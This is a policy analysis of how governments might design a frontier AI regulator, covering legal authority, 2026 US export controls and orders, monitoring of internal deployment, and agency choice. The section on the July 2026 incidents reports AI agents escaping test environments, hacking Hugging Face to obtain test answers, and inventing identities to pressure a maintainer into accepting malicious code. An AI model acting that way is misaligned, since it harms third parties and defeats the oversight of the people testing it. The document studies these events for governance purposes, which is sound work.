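# Designing a Frontier AI Regulator: Authority, Expertise, Monitoring and Delegation

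## What governments decide when they design a frontier AI regulator

A frontier AI regulator is a public body that oversees the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such bodies are new, and few have the powers the word "regulator" suggests. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, which the major developers supply under voluntary agreements, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. The US Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), then called CAISI, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by agreement with developers, some on unreleased models.

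### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The same model can write software, answer a medical question and plan an experiment, so a law about one use of AI, such as hiring or driving, would not cover most of what it can do. "Most capable of its time" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law covers it, preferably before it spends money developing a model.

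Legislators therefore often use a proxy, the amount of computing used to train a model. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which legal duties apply. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) shows that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models but fall below that threshold on outside estimates of their computing.

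Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do, but it is crude. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra computing at the time of use can raise a model's abilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early source of the idea of using training compute. It defined frontier models by the severe dangers they could pose, offered training compute as a first way to find them, and called for safety standards, reporting to government and a means of enforcement.

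### What developers know and governments do not

A developer knows how it trained a model, how the model scored before it added safety filters, what its own engineers use the model for and what has gone wrong, but a government knows only what the developer publishes or agrees to share. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry, and every regulator of a technical industry faces some version of it. For products on the market, the gap narrows without government effort because users complain, researchers test the products and competitors compare them.

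Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company whether or not it is later released publicly, produces far fewer of these signals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why a regulator should care. Staff often work with versions that lack the refusals and filters of the public product. An internal model may also have permission to read and change the company's code and start new training runs, which no outside customer gets. Its work also goes into the next model, so the company's internal choices affect what the public later receives. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of internal code.

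They compare this with two older industries. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must file trial plans and results before they can sell a drug. Without similar rights, an AI regulator would need information to know where to look, but could get that information only by looking. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from September 2025, would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Kwon and Casper read its enforcement as applying only once a system leaves the company.

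Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper confine the term to systems available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition seems better for a regulator, because under the narrower one a model would drop out of the category on the day of its release, even if the company's engineers kept using it with the same permissions.

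### The incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 three organizations reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against real systems during tests of their hacking skill. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the episode mainly to a research model for internal use only and calls it a "warning shot". Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. A configuration error had given the models internet access,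 although their instructions said they had none. UK AISI discovered its own case on July 28 and published it on August 4. It had allowed internet access on purpose, and its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst of them, an agent invented several online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

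The three cases should be treated with care as evidence about AI, because all of them happened in testing with some safeguards switched off, and Anthropic regards its own as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They are better evidence about oversight. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the first two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, searched its records and published what it found. The main model in the OpenAI case was never meant for release, so a duty to submit models for examination before release would not have covered it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) concludes that policymakers should stop asking whether models might one day have such abilities and ask whether existing governance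 is adequate for models that already do.

The incidents sped up a debate over design that had already begun. Mint's *A rogue hack and China at the door* reports that President Trump had signed an order on oversight of the largest labs' models on June 2. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that polices US stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a Senate bill on testing before deployment, introduced the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, and a House bill, introduced on July 23, that would require a way to shut down the most powerful systems.

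By December 4, there were three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a program of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The bills' sponsors differ over how these should work. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act prescribes much less.

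The older question of whether to regulate at all is still disputed. House Speaker Mike Johnson called in September for the labs to regulate themselves, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of an AI cyberattack, thinks existing law on cyberattacks may be enough if the authorities adapt and enforce it. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) quotes him in its case against a new bureaucracy. He has a point about the break-in, since hacking was illegal long before AI agents did it. But that law mostly applies after the damage is done, and it gives officials no way to examine the models beforehand.

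### The seven questions

Most work on AI governance concerns the content of the rules. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law must also provide the institutions that make and implement rules. A government building such an institution must decide seven things.

1. Where does the legal power come from? A regulator can demand documents or stop a model only if some law lets it, or if the company consents. The law may be new, or it may be an old one that officials turn to a new purpose: until about the start of July 2026 the Trump administration had two Anthropic models under export controls.

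2. Which body holds the power? The candidates include a new agency, an existing department and the staff of a president or prime minister. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, ask whether a commission or a single director would better withstand a change of administration, and whether fees from industry could pay for it. In a federation there is also the matter of preemption, that is, whether national law overrides the laws of the states.

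3. Does the state have the expertise to use the power? Elon Musk, the founder of the developer xAI, doubts it. He told the *Economist*, in remarks that Mint reprinted, that an official who is not working at the frontier can hardly judge whether a model should go out, and that competitors have an incentive to keep one another honest. This is a convenient conclusion for a competitor, though the doubt about officials is widely shared.

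4. How does the regulator learn what developers are doing? Somebody has to settle what companies report, how often, and whether officials may inspect for themselves. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose, among other things, how long their internal models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

5. What work goes to private bodies? A government can supervise an industry organization that writes and enforces rules, as with FINRA. It can also license outside verifiers to examine developers, which is the approach of the FRONTIER Act.

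6. What can the regulator do to a company that breaks the rules, or to a model that looks dangerous? Fines punish after the event and a stop order interrupts it. A requirement of approval puts the decision before release, and the burden of delay on the developer.

7. What does the statute itself fix, and what does it leave to the regulator? This includes the compute threshold, and also single words. California's SB 53 explicitly addresses internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that it leaves key trigger terms such as "extensively" undefined.

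Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. UK AISI has staff who can run 122 difficult tests and reconstruct what the agents did, but it can test developers' models only if they agree to provide them. The United States could end up with legal power but too few experts. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the same department's testing center had $10 million a year and no permanent leader when the Associated Press reported on it in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Unless Congress also paid for more staff, the secretary would have to judge the risk largely from what the developer chose to disclose.

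More often, a body has staff but lacks power. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that governments had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the authority to act on their findings. Only 22% of the provisions they mapped are in binding law.

### Two other lists

In *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2026) reduces the design of AI regulation to three choices. The "what" is the part of the technology that the law targets: compute, data or models. The "who" is the regulator. A national government can take on the task itself or pass it to its provinces or to an international body. The "how" is the legal form of the regulation. The scheme suits Huq's purpose of comparing what different countries have done. However, it has no separate category for staff and information, so two countries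 could make the same three choices even if only one could carry out its law.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, July 2026) identifies five unresolved questions that could make the FINRA-style body Hassabis proposed fail: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent. Independence is mostly about money, and the paper compares developers who pay for their own evaluation to the issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. National security matters because a test may reveal information that a hostile state would want, which makes the evaluating body a target for spies. On legitimacy, foreign allies may not accept an American industry-funded body as their arbiter, and such a body might never examine the public's worries about jobs and privacy. The paper also notes that companies now grant access at their own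 discretion, one release at a time, and that expertise is concentrated in the private sector.

Much of this fits inside the seven questions. Independence falls under the choice of body and delegation, access under monitoring, and talent under expertise. Nguyen and colleagues say little about the source of legal power, perhaps because the plan they examine begins with voluntary participation and only later makes it a condition of doing business in the United States.

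Their fifth question, measurement, differs from the others because a legislature cannot settle it by drafting a law. The science of testing frontier models is itself unsettled. Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them, and a certificate is of little use once the developer has changed the model. Even a regulator with ample power and good staff would therefore have uncertain grounds for blocking a release. Nguyen and colleagues advise a new regulator to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring in preference to single test results, and to state openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

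## Where the legal power comes from

Authority is the legal power to demand information from a developer, set requirements, stop a model or punish a company. It is easiest to recognize when a company refuses. If officials have authority, the refusal breaks the law and a court can enforce the demand. If they have only influence, the company is free to refuse, though it may later lose contracts or have worse relations with the officials. Under a voluntary agreement, the company promises something, usually access to its models, but can generally withdraw when it chooses.

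Governments mix these sources of power, and outsiders cannot always tell which one made a company act. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes an early case in which the White House intervened in the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking capabilities. The White House had no specific authority to block a model and no thresholds for intervening. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it would have risked damaging its already poor relationship with the White House. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

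Legal authority also benefits the company. A statute that grants a power usually names who may use it and on what grounds, so a company can argue in court that officials went too far. Informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official, is much harder to challenge.

### Three sources

Officials can regulate AI under a law written for another purpose. This is fast because the legislature doesn't have to pass a new one, but the existing law's terms limit what officials can do.

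They can also work without any new legal power, through executive orders and voluntary commitments. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can create duties for a private company only if it relies on a statute. Both orders and commitments can be made and undone quickly. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

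Passing a new statute takes the longest, but it lets the legislature shape the power to fit the risk, fund the staff and provide for appeals. The statute binds the next administration as well as the current one. In 2026 the United States relied on old laws, an order and voluntary commitments while Congress debated bills.

### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409 was the second attempt at such an order. The first gave the government 90 days to review a model, and Trump dropped it over worries about innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House AI czar until March, stopped opposing the order once the review period fell to 30 days.

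The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests measure how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and the director of the NSA uses them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Government access lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may come some time before the public release.

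Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits only what officials may do under that section and does not stop them from imposing such a requirement under another law. A later clause adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not go to court to hold officials to the 30 days.

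According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration presents the voluntary design as a balance between keeping America's lead in AI and protecting critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer might decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the danger, and that the order neither defines a covered model nor provides new money. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the period ends with the tests unfinished or the two sides still in disagreement. Under the order as written, the developer can go ahead. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favorable, and argues that a mandatory system would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold anyway.

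### The export controls of June 12

Ten days later the government used a different law. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models it had just released, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The company now needed a license before any foreign person could use either model, including people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of Anthropic's own staff were in that group. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

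Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a certain transaction now requires a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue one without the public consultation that a regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department uses such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, though no earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

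According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation under the same act that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

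The two sides give different accounts. According to Sacks, as reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), a company trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the company as Amazon. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export law when it refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that this was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark repeated in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

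The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that BIS withdrew the controls on June 30 after reviewing the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Fable was available worldwide again on July 1. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, with Mythos 5 confined to approved US organizations. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides settled these terms in private, which leaves the next company without guidance.

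### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of the exemptions, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI objected to this process and said it should not become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

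No public order or letter required any of this. OpenAI had, however, watched Anthropic lose two models two weeks before.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a lot to UK AISI, which relies on voluntary access.

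Several writers conclude that the United States now has de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued as early as June 26 that the supposedly voluntary program was really an involuntary preapproval system, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of the foundation, makes a similar case. It argues that no single step amounts to a license, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

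The best evidence for this is an exchange at a House hearing in July, when a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next lab come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that the labs are now aware that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they ignore the process in the order. The process is voluntary, but the risk of that penalty makes it close to compulsory.

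Compliance alone would be weaker evidence of de facto licensing, because industries often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, as Just Security notes in another article. A developer may value early warning of a flaw or good relations with a large customer. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. It is harder to tell whether the term fits later releases, because the rules are secret.

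### The White House Accord of September 29

On September 29 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House set deadlines for the commitments on December 3. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

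The accord is more open than the testing framework, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It also covers the companies' internal practices, which the June order barely addresses. But no statute requires what the companies have promised, so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. The auditors will also start work a month before the minimum standards are due.

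### The argument for using existing powers

The administration has not laid out its reasoning in one place, but its statements imply an argument with three premises: dangerous models already exist or will very soon, Congress is too slow to deal with them, and existing laws give officials enough authority to act in the meantime. If all three premises hold, waiting for a statute means accepting a danger that the government could have stopped.

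Kessler told the House committee that the June letter was based on the department's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He attributed that task to the department's testing center (now CAISSI). He would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July further strengthened the general case for concern.

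But officials who withdraw a single model need to show that it adds to the danger. Anthropic maintained that GPT-5.5 could do what the demonstration had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Rozenshtein found reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed, and nobody should expect it to publish a working attack. But it withheld much more than that. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and the public got no account of the threat.

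De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, and shows how officials could keep the sensitive details secret and publish the rest. She points out that export rules have for decades stated publicly which encryption needs a license, based on key length, while the assessment methods stayed classified. The AI equivalent would be a public list of capabilities or a computing threshold that triggers a review.

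The premise that legislation is slow has held up. Six months after the is-informed letter, Congress had passed none of the major frontier AI bills it was considering, whereas the letter took effect within hours. Kessler explained that such letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and this one had no interagency review.

Slow legislation is a good reason for a temporary measure, but officials could have published criteria on their own authority while they waited. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could list them in a holding category that export law already provides for new technologies. All developers would then know whether the rules applied to them. Kessler answered calls for more rules by saying that more regulation does not equal more national security. That may well be true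 in general, but it is not a reason to make companies guess at rules the government already applies.

The administration's case is weakest on whether its existing powers reach far enough. Export law controls the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

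The government has two replies. The first is that access alone can give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this would persuade a court. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner inside the country the runnable version of a program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The second reply, which Rozenshtein considers, is that the answers themselves may be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That might support a control on dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

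Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning that a court would not dismiss it at first sight. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The *Harvard Law Review* considers emergency economic powers, the obvious alternative, no better, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

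Export law also suits AI models poorly in practice. It sorts people by nationality, so under the letter an American criminal could lawfully have used Fable, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have helped to repair it. The R Street Institute adds that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, such as crates and serial numbers, which software lacks. Export law would also have done little about the internal research model behind OpenAI's July incident, because that model had no foreign customers.

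Even a legal power well suited to the task would leave the problem of officials' discretion. Without published criteria, a company cannot show that it complied, and officials can treat two similar companies differently without giving reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines a president granting one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. In June, there was some reason to suspect retaliation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a contract dispute, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. None of this shows that the letter was an act of revenge, and allies of the administration deny that it was. But without a written standard or a set procedure for appeal, a company has little way of finding out.

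The critics object much less to the power than to how the government obtained it. In its statement, Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Existing powers are easiest to defend as a short-term response to a specific danger, but by December the administration had been relying on them, and on the threat of using them, for six months.

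### Licensing and free speech

A statute would settle where the regulator's power comes from but would face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission before publishing. If a model is speech, requiring a license to release it is a prior restraint.

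The leading precedent also concerned export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share its source code or the paper describing it. A federal district court ruled that both were speech and that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the precedent does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court never took up the question. The appeals court did not extend protection to object code, the form of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read.

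Model weights look more like object code than like Bernstein's program. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written about a 2024 California safety bill that never became law, argues that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. A model's answers are not a human message either, because the developer designed it to talk about nearly anything, including subjects its engineers know nothing about. The legal scholar Peter Salib likewise places AI outputs among the tools and activities that help people speak, such as loudspeakers, which get weaker protection than speech itself. On this view, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and is no broader than that interest requires. Preventing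 mass-casualty weapons would very likely qualify as such an interest.

Another *Lawfare* essay takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which few laws survive. The first position seems stronger for a rule about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, but it weakens against the second as a rule comes closer to restricting what a model may say. Even the defenders of the California bill agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

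Congress need not wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unclear and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The classic list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before a judge rules must be brief, and that the judge must rule quickly. For AI, this would mean public criteria, a fixed period for the regulator's decision, and a prompt hearing at which the regulator has to justify a refusal.

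Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system for models on roughly these lines, even if models are protected speech. They think courts are less likely to accept classifying AI research as secret, because it would restrain scientists directly and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy, because courts are reluctant to find such large powers in old statutes.

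These protections take time, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is already too slow for AI. A regulator that must prepare for a hearing whenever it refuses a release will need its evidence ready within weeks. But the same requirement would make it hard for officials to attach private conditions to a release. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics in return for approval. A judge could discover such a demand by asking for the reasons behind a refusal. In June no judge ruled on the controls before they ended, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

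## Which body holds the power, and who controls it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, because his department has the power to restrict exports. It is less clear that he made the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence than they did. The department's testing center had examined the model days before the letter was sent, but this had little visible effect on the outcome.

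A law can therefore name one body while other people make the body's decisions. The choice of body still matters because it determines the staff, habits and legal powers a regulator starts with. Who controls the body is a separate choice, and in the United States the Supreme Court sharply narrowed the options that same month.

### Where to put a regulator

In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, compared several options for where to house an AI authority. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity* favored governing AI by sector, with the authority mainly identifying high-consequence uses and helping existing agencies regulate them. The 2026 bills target frontier models before anyone has put them to a particular use, but most of SCSP's points about agencies still apply.

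SCSP argued that a new standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place and catch problems that fall between existing departments. The agency would also be slow and costly to set up, and might struggle to hire. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, thinks a new agency offers the most freedom to design a regulator from scratch, but is the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to start work.

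In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a National AI Charter Authority, modeled on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the authority would be funded by charter fees, manage federal testing and check that companies comply. It would approve only companies worth less than $1 billion. Congress would vote on the larger ones, which presumably include every frontier developer, so the authority's experts would not make the most important approval decisions. The plan is a framework and not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

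An office inside an existing department is cheaper and can use the department's legal powers. Hashim and colleagues found that the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December would all put the office in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to WLRN. SCSP cautioned that the host department's existing mission may constrain the office. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, and a regulator that delays a profitable model works against that aim.

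Transformer reports that some members of Congress have therefore discussed other hosts. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while the State and War departments have expertise in diplomacy and military use, respectively. Thomas rejects Energy because it lacks a regulatory culture and would approach every question from an energy perspective. He prefers Commerce, despite its pro-industry stance, because the testing center is already there. He would move frontier testing out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses the center, and make it the core of a separate supervisor. NIST would keep the work on standards, which depends on companies' cooperation. Energy looks like a better host than Thomas allows if most of the work turns out to be classified testing. Commerce is better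 suited to licensing and rule-writing, since its export bureau already does both.

Existing regulators could also take on AI instead of a new body. In the version SCSP favored, each would cover AI in its own field, with the Food and Drug Administration handling medical devices and the highway safety agency handling cars. These agencies already have legal powers, and they know how people use the products and what goes wrong. This approach leaves a large gap for frontier models, because a developer trains a model and uses it internally before the model belongs to any sector. No sector regulator would have been responsible for the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face. Sector regulators are still the natural choice for many finished products, and a frontier regulator would not replace them.

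Another option is to have one existing regulator oversee all frontier models. In July, ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a plan, which Bessent had helped develop, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The president had not yet reviewed the plan. The SEC already supervises FINRA, on which the new body would be based, and Thomas considers its experience with this kind of supervision unmatched. But it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the plan left open who would pay for the new body, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do. Thomas also considers the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission, but rejects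 both because of their political baggage and entrenched cultures.

A security agency would have the clearances and the intelligence about foreign hackers. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies would report serious incidents to the department within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Congress could fix that by redrafting a few lines.

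The secrecy of a security agency is harder to fix. The testing center could share its findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian body. Analysts doubted that this would continue under security agencies, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center worries that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

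The last option is a committee of agencies. The usual American example is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress set up after the 2008 crisis. The Treasury secretary chairs it and the heads of other financial regulators sit on it, as CBS News' *Bessent calls for overhaul of regulator tasked with spotting systemic financial risks* explains. A committee lets agencies combine their information and powers, so one is less likely to miss something another knows. Thomas finds such bodies cumbersome. None of the main bills would make a committee the regulator, but Trump's June order created a similar arrangement by giving the testing framework to three agencies jointly. Some officials complained that this duplicated the testing center's work. When agencies disagree, the White House in practice has to settle the matter. SCSP thought a White House office could mediate neutrally between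 departments, but it could not regulate anyone directly.

Of these, an office in an existing department seems the most practical for the United States, mainly because it could start soonest. But the way Congress is organized may affect the choice as much as the merits do. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills because the full draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Lieu's bill, which gives the power to Homeland Security, is before the Homeland Security Committee, and members have some reason to prefer an agency that their own committee oversees.

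### What makes a regulator independent

An independent regulator can reach a conclusion that powerful people dislike, announce it and act on it. Four arrangements affect whether a regulator can do this, and it may be strong in one and weak in another.

Control over the regulator depends first on who appoints and removes its head. Removal usually matters more, because an appointment happens once, while a director who can be fired at any time has to consider that risk with every finding. Control also depends on the budget, since a legislature that sets it every year can cut it to punish an unwelcome decision. Funding the regulator through industry fees avoids this but makes it depend on the companies it oversees.

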